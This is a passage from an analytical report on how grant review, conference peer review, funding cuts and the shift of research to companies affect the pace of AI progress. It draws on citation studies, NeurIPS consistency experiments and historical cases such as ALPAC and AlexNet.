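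Even a penalty this small can matter when money is scarce. If a funder accepts the top sixth of proposals, a fall of 4.5 percentile points pushes out about a quarter of those that would otherwise have succeeded. Boudreau and colleagues cite evidence that researchers abandon between a third and a half of rejected projects. At those rates, the penalty would end roughly one in ten of the novel projects that would otherwise have been funded.

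The experiment does not establish whether those projects deserved funding. The experimenters assigned evaluators at random but could not randomize how novel the proposals were. The penalty for novelty remained after they controlled for the applicants' publications, citations and topics, but very novel proposals may still be worse investments on average, in which case the reviewers were right to penalize them.

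The experiment also found a bias in expert judgment that may apply more easily to AI. Reviewers gave lower scores to proposals closer to their own expertise, with a gap of about one point on a ten-point scale between the closest and most distant proposals. Reviewers were randomly assigned, so this effect is causal. The likely reason is that specialists notice more flaws. A committee of language-model experts might therefore score a language-model proposal lower than a mixed committee would.

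AI researchers can often avoid grant reviewers' bias against novel ideas. They can test an idea on a few rented chips and apply for funding once they have a result, or take it to a company whose managers do not need outside reviewers' approval. The bias should matter most where researchers must win a competition to get substantial computing time.

### Large fields and famous papers

A new idea has to attract readers as well as get past reviewers. Chu and Evans (2021), in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, examined 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers in 241 subjects and found that when a field publishes more papers each year, its most-cited papers become harder to displace.

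ZME Science gives the example of electrical engineering, a field fairly close to machine learning. When the field produced about 10,000 papers a year, the top 1% drew around 9% of citations and the bottom half drew 44%. At more than 100,000 papers a year, the top 1% drew almost 17% and the bottom half only 20%.

Large fields are usually also old, so it is hard to tell whether size or age causes the concentration of citations. In *Supplementary Information for Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science*, Chu and Evans cannot rule out that time produces both the extra papers and the concentration, because a young field explores until it finds a productive set of ideas and then grows because of them. If so, publishing fewer papers would not bring more new ideas to the top.

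Chu and Evans's data end in 2014, just as machine learning began its fastest growth, and the years since offer evidence for and against their findings. The transformer appeared in 2017 in an already crowded field and within about three years had displaced the previous standard design for language. A large field can therefore adopt a new idea quickly if the idea clearly works better. Since then, however, most researchers have refined transformers, and software and chips increasingly suit that design. An alternative that needed several years of work to catch up would face the kind of disadvantage that Chu and Evans describe.

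### The dispute over disruptive science

The most famous and most disputed evidence of a slowdown comes from a 2023 *Nature* paper by Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk. They analyzed 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents and reported that both had become steadily less disruptive since the middle of the twentieth century.

As Curry and Waltman (2026), in *Disruption eruption*, explain, the measure rests on what later authors cite. If they cite a paper without citing the work it built on, the paper counts as disruptive. If they cite both, it counts as consolidating earlier work. Let *F* be the number of later papers that cite only the paper in question, *B* the number that cite both the paper and something in its reference list, and *R* the number that cite only works in that list. The index is then

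CD = (*F* − *B*) / (*F* + *B* + *R*),

which runs from −1 to +1.

The formula makes the index very sensitive to missing data. A paper with *F* = 30, *B* = 50 and *R* = 120 scores −0.1. If the database is missing the paper's reference list, all 80 papers that cite it appear to cite it alone, *B* and *R* become zero, and the score jumps to +1. Old papers are more likely to have missing references, which inflates their average score and makes later decades look worse by comparison.

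Vincent Holst and colleagues made this criticism in *Nature* in August 2026. According to VUB, the Brussels university where Holst works, almost all of the decline disappears once the errors are corrected, but Holst and his colleagues claim in their article's title only that such errors "can partially drive" it. Park and his co-authors replied the same day. INSEAD, Park's business school, reports that they reran the analysis with the critics' data, exclusions and statistical model and still found a decline as large as the gap between an average paper and one by a Nobel laureate. They also found that a fifth of the works in the critics' sample were items such as obituaries and book reviews, which have no references because they are not research.

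Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2025), in *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation*, argue that the growth of citation also distorts the trend. Longer reference lists give later authors more ways to cite a paper's sources. This raises *B* and *R*, which lowers a positive score even if the research has not changed.

Little of this affects a forecast of AI. The index is a poor guide to technical importance because, as Narayanan and Kapoor note, it does not class AlphaFold, the AI system that predicts protein structures, as disruptive. The decline in the original study is also in average disruptiveness, while the number of highly disruptive works stayed roughly stable, according to *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (2026), an inventory of research on the question. If a few ideas supply most algorithmic progress, the frontier depends much more on how many of them appear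 each year than on their share of a growing number of papers.

Scientists' age may explain part of any real decline in innovation. Hindustan Times' *Why science is becoming less innovative* describes a study of 12.5 million scientists, who became less likely to produce disruptive work as their careers went on. Older scientists also cited older papers, and the effect grew in the United States after universities could no longer force professors to retire at 70. Ageing should slow machine learning less than most sciences because the field has drawn in so many young researchers.

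### Shared data, code and scores

The main reason to doubt that these findings apply to AI is that machine learning researchers can check results unusually quickly. The Stanford statistician David Donoho calls this "frictionless reproducibility" in *Data Science at the Singularity* (2024). Researchers share their data and code that others can run, and they compete on a public task with an agreed score. A newcomer can download last month's best method, confirm its score, change one part and publish the result if the score improves.

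Publish-or-perish does less harm in AI research because other people can add a published improvement to their own systems within days. Researchers still earn papers for safe, incremental work, as in any field, but that work accumulates, as the 82 improvements of the NanoGPT speedrun did. In *The Mechanics of Frictionless Reproducibility* (2024), Benjamin Recht, a computer scientist at Berkeley, likewise attributes much of the field's progress to a cycle of copying and competing.

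Researchers in other sciences share data and code much less often than AI researchers do. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a study of 1,800 biomedical papers whose authors had promised to share their data and code, which found that 93% did not. Another team requested the same materials for 204 papers in *Science* and received responses for only 44%.

A public score can also help an unfashionable idea get past reviewers. Neural networks were a minority interest in computer vision when Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton entered one in the 2012 ImageNet contest, in which programs label photographs. Their network, later known as AlexNet, had an error rate of about 15%, against 26% for the runner-up. The organisers had tested every entry on the same pictures, so nobody needed to find the idea plausible to accept the result. Most of the field switched to neural networks within a few years.

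### Gains that disappeared under fair comparison

Researchers also chase higher scores, and some of the progress they reported this way was not real. A classic example comes from metric learning, which trains a network to place similar images close together. Papers had claimed to more than double the accuracy of methods a decade old. In *A Metric Learning Reality Check* (2020), Kevin Musgrave, Serge Belongie and Ser-Nam Lim retested the methods, giving each the same network and the same amount of tuning, and found that the improvement over the years was marginal at best. Earlier researchers had often paired their new method with a stronger network than the old one had used, or had tuned it on the test data.

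Later studies found the same problem in work on language models. In 2021, Sharan Narang and colleagues at Google tested many published modifications of the transformer in one shared codebase, and most brought no meaningful gain. Inventors of new optimizers, the procedures that adjust a model's weights during training, had claimed to train models 1.4 to 2 times as fast as the standard method. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025), Kaiyue Wen and colleagues tuned the standard method equally well and found a smaller speedup. It shrank further as models grew, to about 1.1 times at 1.2 billion parameters, which is far smaller than frontier models.

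Such results were not typical, and the benchmark gains of the 2010s were largely real. In 2019 Recht and three colleagues built a new test set for ImageNet by repeating the original procedure and ran existing models on it. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but the models stayed in almost the same order, and each point gained on the old test corresponded to slightly more than a point on the new one. Years of competition on the same test images had therefore produced real improvement. The failures occur mostly in comparisons between similar methods, where differences are small and better tuning of one method can hide which is best.

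A frontier AI company that reads about a faster optimizer has to test it before risking a large training run, and if the claim is false, the compute and researchers' time spent on the tests are lost. But a false claim rarely gets into a frontier model, because the company can see that its own results have not improved. Academic incentives therefore waste much of the work done in universities and some of the time of people who check it, but have little effect on the methods that companies use.

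A more serious loss could come from ideas that are better only in large runs. University researchers mostly compete at sizes they can afford, and a method that loses at small scale does not earn them a paper. Retests like those of Musgrave and Wen would miss this bias because nobody publishes the losing methods.

### Early funding cuts and the computers of the time

Past government funding cuts show what happens to AI when research money disappears, which surveys and citation counts cannot. In 1966 the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), which American agencies had set up to judge machine translation, reported that computers translated more slowly and less accurately than people and cost about twice as much. American funding for the field nearly vanished and stayed low for over a decade.

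If funding had continued, researchers would probably have kept writing grammatical rules by hand. Machine translation later succeeded by learning from large collections of translated text. Warren Weaver, an American mathematician, had proposed using statistics as early as 1949, and Peter Brown and his colleagues at IBM revived the idea in *A Statistical Approach to Machine Translation* (1990). They blamed the long gap on weak computers and a shortage of machine-readable text, and noted that computers had become 100,000 times as fast since 1950. More money after 1966 might have produced the text collections sooner, but it could not have produced the faster computers.

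The cut may have helped later research. When the American defence research agency DARPA returned to funding speech and language work in the 1980s, its managers wanted to avoid the charge that the field produced impressive demonstrations but no progress, so they required teams to use shared data and a common test. The benchmark culture that Donoho credits with the speed of modern AI grew partly out of that requirement.

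Britain cut public funding for AI after the mathematician James Lighthill reviewed the field for the Science Research Council in 1973. He argued that methods which worked on toy problems would fail on real ones because the number of possibilities to search grows explosively. Only a few universities kept public support until the government launched a new computing programme in 1983. Lighthill's report mostly slowed research in Britain. American laboratories continued their work, although DARPA also reduced its AI spending in the mid-1970s.

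Training AlexNet took about 5 × 10¹⁷ operations. Dividing that number by the peak speed of earlier machines shows how long they would have needed, which gives an idea of how far computing held the field back in those years.

| Machine | Date | Operations per second | Time to train AlexNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDC 6600, the fastest computer in the mid-1960s | 1964 | 3 × 10⁶ | 5,000 years |
| Cray-1 supercomputer | 1976 | 1.6 × 10⁸ | 100 years |
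| Processor in a good desktop computer | 2004 | 10¹⁰ | 19 months |
| Two graphics cards, as used for AlexNet | 2012 | 3 × 10¹² | 2 days (in practice 5 to 6) |

No decision by a British research council could have brought forward a result that would have taken a century to compute on the best supercomputer of the 1970s. The funding cuts did drive people out of the field, and they could have delayed theory, such as better ways to train small networks. But a lost decade of research in the 1970s probably delayed the frontier of the 2010s by much less than ten years, since researchers had a long time to recover the ideas before hardware was fast enough to use them.

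### A small grant at the right time

By 2004, computing gave much less protection against a bad funding decision. That year, the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR) began a programme on neural computation under Geoffrey Hinton, when many reviewers regarded neural networks as a dead end. The modest funding kept a scattered group of researchers, including Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, in regular contact. Like HHMI, CIFAR made a long commitment, let researchers choose their topics and tolerated unfashionable work.

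The programme's members later produced much of early deep learning. In 2014, Bengio's group in Montreal published the attention mechanism, which lets a network pick out the relevant parts of a text. The transformer is built around this mechanism. If the return on a grant depends on a few rare ideas, the programme may be one of the best investments any research funder has made.

It is harder to estimate how much later deep learning would have arrived without CIFAR, but a delay of a year or two seems plausible. Graphics cards became easy to program for general computing in 2007, and the ImageNet data appeared in 2009. In Switzerland, outside the Canadian programme, Dan Cireşan, Jürgen Schmidhuber and colleagues were training deep networks on graphics cards by 2010 and winning image-recognition contests in 2011. AlexNet also did not use the layer-by-layer training that had made Hinton's 2006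 work famous. A ten-year delay would require everyone else to have overlooked a method that had become cheap to try and was winning contests. Even a two-year delay in 2012 would have shrunk by now, because researchers who started later could have used newer chips immediately.

### American cuts and grant rules since 2025

In 2025 the US National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of American academic computer science, cancelled more than 1,500 grants, and the White House proposed cutting the agency's budget by over half for 2026. Congress rejected most of that cut. The White House had also asked agencies to protect AI research, so AI was less threatened than the NSF's budget as a whole, though cuts to mathematics or statistics can affect it indirectly.

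Grant rules have also become more burdensome. *The Industrialization of Academic Research* (2026) is a computer scientist's account of a speech by Marcia McNutt, president of the National Academy of Sciences. Her chart shows federal research requirements growing from zero in 1990, where the chart begins, to well over 300. Researchers now spend close to half their time on compliance. The Office of Management and Budget has also proposed requiring every grant to pass a political review.

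The figure of one half covers all sciences, and rules on subjects such as animal experiments or hazardous materials take up little of a machine-learning researcher's day. Even if the figure held for AI, removing every requirement would at most double academics' research time. On the earlier assumption that universities supply a fifth of algorithmic progress, the frontier would again speed up by no more than about 8%. The upward trend in the number of rules matters more for forecasting, because a growing burden, unlike a constant one, keeps lowering the rate of progress.

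Unlike in 1966 or 1973, companies now pay for most frontier research. If American universities supply a tenth of all algorithmic progress and funding cuts remove 30% of their contribution, algorithmic growth falls by 3% and total growth by about 1.2%. After a year, the frontier would be less than a week behind where it would otherwise have been, a delay too small for any index of AI capability to detect. Companies and foreign universities would probably replace some of the lost work, and laid-off academics can continue their research at companies.

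Funding cuts also have a slower effect, by reducing the number of researchers who are trained. Companies recruit many of their researchers from doctoral programmes, which usually take five or six years in the United States. A student whom a department could not afford to admit in 2026 could have been hired in about 2031. The missing graduates will matter little to the pace of capability development if AI systems are doing most of the research by then, but if human judgment is still scarce, companies could be short of researchers years after Congress has restored the money.

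## Whether peer review delays AI progress

University researchers officially share their results through peer review, in which other researchers judge a paper before a journal or conference publishes it. Machine-learning researchers publish mostly at conferences, especially the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) and the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR).

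Peer review could slow AI progress by holding good papers back for months or by rejecting good ideas, which their authors then drop. It could also lead researchers to choose work that reviewers like over work that matters more.

### The conference cycle

Authors who submitted to NeurIPS 2021 waited four months for a decision, according to the dates in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023).

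| Step | Date in 2021 | Days since submission |
|---|---|---|
| Authors submit | 28 May | 0 |
| Reviewers write their reviews | until 3 August | 67 |
| Authors reply | until 10 August | 74 |
| Reviewers and area chairs discuss and decide | until 28 September | 123 |
| Authors present at the conference | December | about 190 |

Other conference cycles take about as long. NeurIPS set its abstract deadline for 4 May 2026, seven months before its December meeting. ICML's next deadline is 22 January 2027, six months before the conference opens (Huang, Mairal and colleagues, *New Peer Review Policies for ICML 2027*). ICLR's deadline usually falls around the end of September. With these three deadlines, a paper finished on a random date waits about two months on average for the next one.

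Authors can post a preprint on or before the day they submit a paper, and other researchers can usually read it within days, without waiting for the review process to finish. Without a preprint, only the committee can see a paper while NeurIPS reviews it.

Authors do not seem to lose anything by posting a preprint instead of waiting for peer review. *What Drives Paper Acceptance* (2025) matched 14,012 conference papers to preprints and found that reviewers accepted papers with a preprint more often than papers without one. Papers posted at or after submission had an acceptance rate 6.4 percentage points higher than papers posted before it. These differences do not prove that preprints help, because strong research groups may be more likely to post them.

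### One paper, two committees

To measure how much NeurIPS decisions depend on luck, the organisers in 2014 and 2021 picked about 10% of submissions at random and sent each to two independent committees. Cortes and Lawrence (2021), who ran the 2014 experiment, revisit it in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, and Beygelzimer and colleagues report the 2021 experiment.

| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
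| Papers compared | 166 | 882 |
| Committees disagreed | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| Disagreement expected from random decisions | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | 49.5% | 50.6% |
| Rejected papers that the other committee accepted | 17.5% | 14.9% |

The committees did better than chance, but about half of the accepted papers would have been different if NeurIPS had repeated its review. Some of the disagreement was over borderline papers, and when Beygelzimer and colleagues excluded cases that an area chair had marked as borderline, disagreement in 2021 fell to 16%. The committees agreed least about which papers were best. One picked 29 papers for special presentation and the other picked 25, but only three papers were on both lists.

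Cortes and Lawrence also checked whether reviewers' scores predicted citations seven years later. They found no correlation among accepted papers and a weak one (0.22) among rejected papers, and concluded that reviewers are good at spotting poor papers but bad at spotting excellent ones. Failing to spot excellent papers is worrying if most algorithmic progress comes from a few rare ideas.

Random errors in peer review do less damage than consistent ones because authors can resubmit. If a good paper has a 50% chance of acceptance each time, it needs two submissions on average, which take about eight months of review. It has a 94% chance of being accepted within four submissions.

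Preprints remove nearly all of this eight-month delay. Some remains when researchers choose to wait for acceptance or need a company's permission to publish. If nobody posted preprints, and researchers needed a year to build the next advance on a paper they had read, waiting for acceptance would lengthen each round from 12 months to 20 and slow university research by 40%. If universities supply a fifth of algorithmic progress and algorithms supply 41% of total growth, as in the earlier examples, the frontier would then advance about 3% more slowly.

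### Different standards for different topics

Resubmitting is less likely to help when every committee shares the same bias. Grant reviewers' dislike of very novel proposals may be one such bias. Conference reviewers also seem to apply different standards to different research topics.

Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Reviewer Scores Are Not Comparable Across Research Areas in ML Peer Review*, sorted 50,289 papers submitted to ICLR between 2021 and 2026 into 219 topics and compared papers with the same average score. Among papers scoring about 5 out of 10, ICLR accepted 52.6% in the five most favoured topics and 6.6% in the five least favoured, the largest ratio they found. In 2026 the median gap in acceptance rates between two topics at that score was about 6 percentage points.

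The differences are not necessarily unfair, because reviewers in one field may score more harshly than those in another, and area chairs may know this and correct for it. Xu and colleagues could not measure the papers' true quality, and their data cover only one conference.

Their figures also suggest that ICLR favours fashionable subjects. In 2026 it accepted an average of 32.5% of papers across ten fast-growing topics, such as language-model agents and methods that give a model more computing time to answer. The average was about 25% across ten older topics that were growing slowly or shrinking, and the rate for convolutional networks, the type used in AlexNet, was 16%. Companies at the frontier already work on many of the fast-growing topics, so this preference probably does not slow capability development in the short run and may help it. Any slowdown would come later, if researchers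 neglected alternatives to the transformer.

### More papers and AI-written reviews

Submissions have grown sharply. ICLR received 19,525 valid submissions for 2026, up from 11,603 submissions a year earlier, according to its retrospective (ICLR, 2026) and its fact sheet. The retrospective also reports that 18,054 reviewers wrote 76,139 reviews for the 2026 conference. The table gives recent figures for the three main conferences and for the Conference on Computer Vision and Pattern Recognition (CVPR). They come from ICLR, ICML (2026), NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025) and the Computer Vision Foundation's *CVPR 2026 Fields 16,000+ Paper Submissions on Technical Advances in AI* (2026).

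| Conference | Submissions | Accepted | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICML 2026 | 24,661 | 6,552 | 26.6% |
| NeurIPS 2025 | 21,575 | 5,290 | 24.5% |
| ICLR 2026 | 19,525 | 5,355 | 27.4% |
| CVPR 2026 | 16,092 | 4,089 | 25.4% |

This large growth in submissions has hardly lengthened the wait for a decision, because conferences have fixed dates. NeurIPS took 95 days to decide on 1,678 papers in 2014 and 123 days to decide on 9,122 in 2021. Disagreement between its review committees did not clearly rise between those years, but submissions have more than doubled since.

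Reviewing takes researchers' time. ICLR's reviewers wrote about four reviews each in 2026. If each review takes five hours, which is a guess, a researcher who reviews for four such conferences a year spends about 84 hours on it, or a little over 4% of their working time. On the same assumptions about universities, that would slow frontier AI progress by less than half a percent, even if reviewers learned nothing useful from the papers.

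Replying to reviewers also takes time, and authors have good reason to put effort into it. Kargaran, Nikeghbal and colleagues (2025) found in *Insights from the ICLR Peer Review and Rebuttal Process* that 23% of scores at ICLR 2025 rose after the authors replied. Nearly a fifth of the papers that ranked in the top 30% before the replies fell out of it afterwards. Authors may therefore spend weeks on extra experiments mainly to satisfy a reviewer.

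Authors lose little by submitting weak papers. In *Position*, Zhong (2026) argues that they can resubmit rejected work indefinitely without immediate penalty, so limits on papers per author barely reduce the reviewing load. ICML's organisers complain of "thinly sliced contributions", meaning many papers with small variations on one theme. In *What's New in ICML 2026 Peer Review*, Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues say generative AI has made the problem worse.

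Some authors and reviewers now have AI write their papers and reviews. ICLR found many submissions that cited nonexistent papers, and rejected every submission in which its organisers confirmed this by hand. It also ran two AI-text detectors on all reviews and told area chairs which reviews both had flagged as entirely machine-written.

ICML hid watermarks in the papers it sent out for review to catch reviewers who had agreed not to use language models and then uploaded a paper to one. *Information Transit Got the Wrong Man*, a post on Benjamin Recht's blog argmin, reports that ICML flagged about 800 reviews and rejected about 500 papers by the reviewers responsible. The flagged reviews were only about 1% of the total, according to Zhong. The true share of AI-written reviews is probably higher, because the watermarks could not catch anyone who removed them or typed in a summary of the paper.

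### A game between authors and reviewers

AI-written papers and AI-written reviews could reinforce each other. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how this could happen, using a model from evolutionary game theory in which people gradually switch to whatever benefits them more.

The model has two populations, authors and reviewers. Authors choose between acceptance-oriented work, designed to get past reviewers, and exploratory work, which may matter more but is harder to produce. Reviewers choose between careful review and proxy review, which relies on signs of quality that are easy to check, such as polish and completeness. Humans and AI systems can follow any of these strategies.

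An author's payoff is the chance of acceptance times the value of an acceptance, minus the cost of the work. Proxy review makes acceptance-oriented work more likely to succeed, so the work pays better as proxy review spreads. A reviewer who switches to proxy review saves time but gives up the satisfaction or credit that comes from judging accurately. The time saved grows as acceptance-oriented authors flood the system with papers. Let *x* be the share of authors who do acceptance-oriented work and *y* the share of reviews that use proxies. With the numbers that Liu and colleagues chose, the gains from switching are

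author's gain from acceptance-oriented work = −0.1 + 0.4*y*

reviewer's gain from proxy review = −0.2 + 0.4*x*

Authors prefer acceptance-oriented work once more than a quarter of reviews use proxies, and reviewers prefer proxies once more than half of authors do acceptance-oriented work. Below both thresholds, careful review rewards exploration and reviewers have few enough papers to review carefully, so both habits disappear. Above both thresholds, each habit makes the other more advantageous until everyone has adopted them. Both outcomes are stable because nobody gains by changing alone. If a community starts above one threshold and below the other, the result depends on the exact starting point and on whether authors or reviewers adapt faster.

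In the example, the scientific value of accepted work is 0.65 per submission in the careful outcome and 0.39 in the proxy outcome, a loss of 40%, although the conference accepts the same number of papers in both. Liu and colleagues chose all these numbers for illustration. The loss follows from their assumption that an acceptance-oriented paper is worth 0.6 times as much as an exploratory one. When they raised that figure to 1.2, the proxy outcome became the better one. The model describes a way review could go wrong, and nobody has measured whether machine learning is near either threshold.

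The version with faster production is the most relevant to AI tools. If acceptance-oriented authors can submit two papers for every exploratory one, they earn 0.70, compared with 0.45 for exploratory authors, even when every reviewer is careful. The good outcome then becomes unstable even if reviewing has not gotten worse first.

AI researchers also have rewards that the basic model leaves out. A method that works can attract users and job offers from a preprint alone. Using their own numbers, Liu and colleagues calculate that researchers gain more from exploratory work if it brings a separate reward worth more than 0.3 of an acceptance, even if every reviewer uses proxies. A working method could easily be worth that much to researchers who hope to join a frontier company, but it may be worth less to a doctoral student who needs three accepted papers to graduate.

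Even if the 40% loss were real and applied to everything universities contribute, progress at the frontier would slow by only about 3%, as in the example without preprints.

### Influential papers that reviewers rejected

Several of the best-known machine learning papers were initially rejected in peer review, so their dates offer a practical test of whether rejection delays ideas.

In 2013, Tomas Mikolov and colleagues at Google introduced word2vec, a fast way to represent words as lists of numbers so that related words get similar lists. Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean, also at Google, developed knowledge distillation, which trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one. RoBERTa, from Facebook and the University of Washington, showed that Google's language model BERT improved greatly with longer training on more text. Albert Gu and Tri Dao designed Mamba as an alternative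 to the transformer that handles long texts with less computation.

| Paper | Preprint | Rejection | Early use | Acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| word2vec | January 2013 | ICLR, spring 2013 | Google releases the code, summer 2013 | Workshop in May 2013; follow-up paper at NeurIPS, December 2013 |
| Distillation | March 2015 | NeurIPS, autumn 2014 | Researchers in Montreal post an extension, December 2014 | Workshop only, December 2014 |
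| RoBERTa | July 2019 | ICLR, December 2019 | Hugging Face adds it to its software library, August 2019 | None at a major conference |
| Mamba | December 2023 | ICLR, January 2024 | AI21 Labs releases Jamba, a large model built partly on it, March 2024 | Conference on Language Modeling, 2024 |

People outside the team that built RoBERTa were using it four months before ICLR rejected the paper, and the rejection did not limit what they could do with the model. AI21 Labs trained and released a large Mamba-based model within four months of the Mamba preprint, before any conference had accepted the paper. Google released word2vec publicly before the follow-up paper appeared.

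Distillation is the least clear case, because the preprint came about six months after the rejection. By then Hinton had presented the idea in talks and the Montreal group was already extending it, so outsiders probably lost a few months at most, and Google's own teams did not have to wait.

These four papers are a biased sample, since we know about them only because they succeeded. Most of the authors were famous or worked for large companies, and people read their preprints whatever the reviewers thought. A rejected preprint by an unknown student may find no readers, and the student may give up.

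Cortes and Lawrence searched for all 1,264 papers that NeurIPS rejected in 2014 and found 680, which gives some idea of how many rejected papers disappear. Of those 680, other conferences and journals had published 427, and 177 were only arXiv preprints. One rejected paper had more citations by 2021 than all but two of the accepted ones. Cortes and Lawrence do not name it, but the paper on distillation is an obvious candidate.

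The search found no trace of the other 584 papers, or 46%. This allows a rough upper estimate of the loss. NeurIPS rejected about 16,300 papers in 2025. If another committee would have accepted 14.9% of them, as in 2021, that is about 2,400 papers. If 46% of those disappeared, about 1,100 were lost, or 14% of all the papers that at least one committee would accept. If the lost papers were as valuable as the rest, the frontier would advance about 1.2% more slowly, or less than 0.2 points a year on Epoch's index.

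The actual loss from such errors is probably smaller than the estimate. Researchers whose papers narrowly miss acceptance are more likely to resubmit than those whose papers had little chance, some of the missing papers appeared later under new titles, and another team often has the same idea within a year or two. But the estimate counts only ideas on which two committees would disagree, so it leaves out ideas that every committee would wrongly reject and ideas that researchers never wrote up because they expected rejection.

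## What companies publish and what they keep secret

Grant rules and peer review can slow frontier AI development only to the extent that developers rely on university research, and they rely on it less than they used to. Companies now build nearly all the leading models and employ many of the people who could improve them, so a few managers who decide what their staff may publish could affect the pace of AI more than any conference committee does.

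### The shift from universities to companies

Until the early 2000s, universities and companies did about equal amounts of AI research, according to Eastwood's *Study*, a summary of a 2023 *Science* paper by Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson. Universities still produced most of the best-performing models around 2012. By 2022, company teams produced 25 such models and university teams produced two (Liang, Zhuang and colleagues, *The complementary contributions of academia and industry to AI research*, 2024). Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, the newest count, attributes more than 90% of notable models to companies.

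At the time of the *Science* paper, about 70% of new AI PhD graduates took jobs in industry, up from 20% two decades earlier. The number of university research posts had stayed roughly flat since 2006, while company hiring had risen eightfold.

This movement may have stopped. Business Data Solutions' *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026), a summary of the Stanford report, says the number of new AI doctorates in the United States and Canada rose 22% between 2022 and 2024, and that the new graduates went into academia instead of industry. It is unclear whether most graduates did so or only the additional ones.

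A researcher who stays at a university has far less computing power than one who joins a company. The *Science* paper found that company models were on average 29 times as large as university models. American civilian agencies gave universities $1.5 billion for AI research in 2021, as much as Google spent on its DeepMind laboratory alone in 2019.

### Where the methods in large models came from

Counts of models understate what universities contribute, because a company can build its model from methods that academics published. In *Who is leading in AI?*, Cottier, Besiroglu and Owen (2023) traced the methods used in the ten largest publicly documented language models of the time. They found 26 that came at least partly from companies, of which Google originated 14, OpenAI five and Meta three. They left out purely academic methods, so the universities' share can't be calculated from their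 count.

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 methods that Meta and the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two leading open models of 2024, and records whether each method came from a university or a company. The following counts group the methods by date.

| Date of the method | Methods | From universities | Share |
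|---|---|---|---|
| 2014–2019 | 10 | 4 | 40% |
| 2020–2024 | 26 | 3 | 12% |
| All | 36 | 7 | 19% |

The total is very close to the one-fifth share assumed in the estimates for grants and peer review. The fall after 2019 suggests that a tenth may be more accurate for recent work, which would halve those estimates. With so few methods, however, chance could explain the fall.

The count is biased in both directions. Developers tend to cite their own work, and DeepSeek invented five of the methods on the list. Without those five, the universities' share rises to 23%. Some entries that Barnett assigns to industry also had academic authors. Tim Dettmers, for example, was a doctoral student at the University of Washington when he led the work on LLM.int8(), a way to run large models with less memory. On the other hand, the list covers only the initial training of open models, and the most advanced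 companies may use many methods they haven't published.

Counting every method equally is also misleading if a few ideas supply most of the progress. In the reconstruction by Gundlach and colleagues, most of the progress comes from the transformer and Chinchilla scaling, both developed at Google companies. If methods were weighted by their effect on efficiency, the universities' direct share would be very small. But the transformer relies on the attention mechanism from Bengio's group at the University of Montreal, and Barnett's list credits only the paper that introduced each method, not the earlier work behind it.

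Universities can still do some of this research. Barnett added up the compute used for the experiments in each original paper and found that researchers could have developed about half of the 36 methods with no more than eight of Nvidia's H100 chips, which many university groups can afford. Nine of the methods needed almost no computation, mostly because they reorganised a calculation without changing its result. These figures exclude failed experiments and the later large-scale tests that persuade a company to adopt a method.

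However, the computing power needed for a typical new method has grown 2.1-fold a year, while the amount a fixed budget buys has grown only about 1.3-fold. A university group with a flat budget therefore falls behind by a factor of about 1.6 a year, or roughly 12 over five years. If the trend continues, the median method in 2028 will need about 1,000 H100s.

### Do companies narrow the range of research?

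Universities might still be important to the frontier if they produce unusual ideas that companies miss. Liang and colleagues looked for such ideas in AI conference papers up to 2020. They treated a paper as novel if it cited earlier works that are rarely cited together. By this measure, the median paper from a university team in 2020 was 2.8 times as novel as the median paper from a company team. Company papers were cited more than university papers. Papers by mixed teams were cited most, but they were less novel than those by purely academic teams.

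Zhao, Zhao and Zhang (2026), in *Exploring Novelty Differences between Industry and Academia*, found a much smaller gap. They examined 17,783 papers and 25,305 American patents on language processing from 2000 to 2022. Software extracted the methods, tools, datasets and metrics mentioned in each document, and a language model measured how much these items differ in meaning. A document scores as more novel if it combines many items that differ widely.

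University and company papers had almost the same average novelty (0.101 and 0.099). After adjusting for team size and other factors, Zhao and colleagues found that university papers had 23% higher odds of being in the most novel tenth, though this result was barely significant even by a weak standard. If a company paper had a 9% chance of being in that group, a comparable university paper would have about an 11% chance. For patents, the odds were 45% higher for universities, but universities file few patents and may choose their most unusual work for them. Companies were ahead in new combinations involving datasets, probably because they have more data.

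Companies could also narrow the field by funding research that builds mainly on other company research. Gnewuch and Ruas (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, tested this with about 49,800 papers from ten leading conferences. Industry-funded papers cited other industry-funded papers 2 percentage points more than average. The paper's title refers to "greater insularity", but publicly funded papers and papers without declared funding favoured their own group even more. Industry-funded papers sent 77% of their citations to their ten most-cited fields, compared with 75% for papers with other funding and 72% for those with none. They also cited work that was about three months newer on average.

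These differences are small, but the true differences may be larger. Gnewuch and Ruas identified funding from each paper's acknowledgements, so a paper by company employees that thanks no funder would probably count as unfunded. Their data also end in 2022, just as ChatGPT gave companies a stronger reason to concentrate on language models.

Academics have an incentive to follow companies' choice of topics. *Towards Industrial Convergence* (Houssard, 2025) compared papers and the code released with them, and found that mixed teams of academics and company researchers chose questions and working methods closer to those of companies. These teams' papers and code were also more successful, so an academic who wants citations has good reason to join one.

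Concentrating researchers on transformers speeds up frontier development now, because each improvement applies to models that companies already run at large scale. It slows development later if a better alternative exists and too few people are looking for it. None of these studies measures that slowdown, but the difference in very novel papers, 11% against 9%, suggests that it is modest.

### From open publication to embargoes

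For about a decade, companies attracted academics partly by promising to let them keep publishing. Google's researchers published the transformer in 2017, and OpenAI built its GPT models on it. By 2023 Google had invented more of the methods used in large language models than any other company, yet OpenAI had carried out the largest known training run, for GPT-4.

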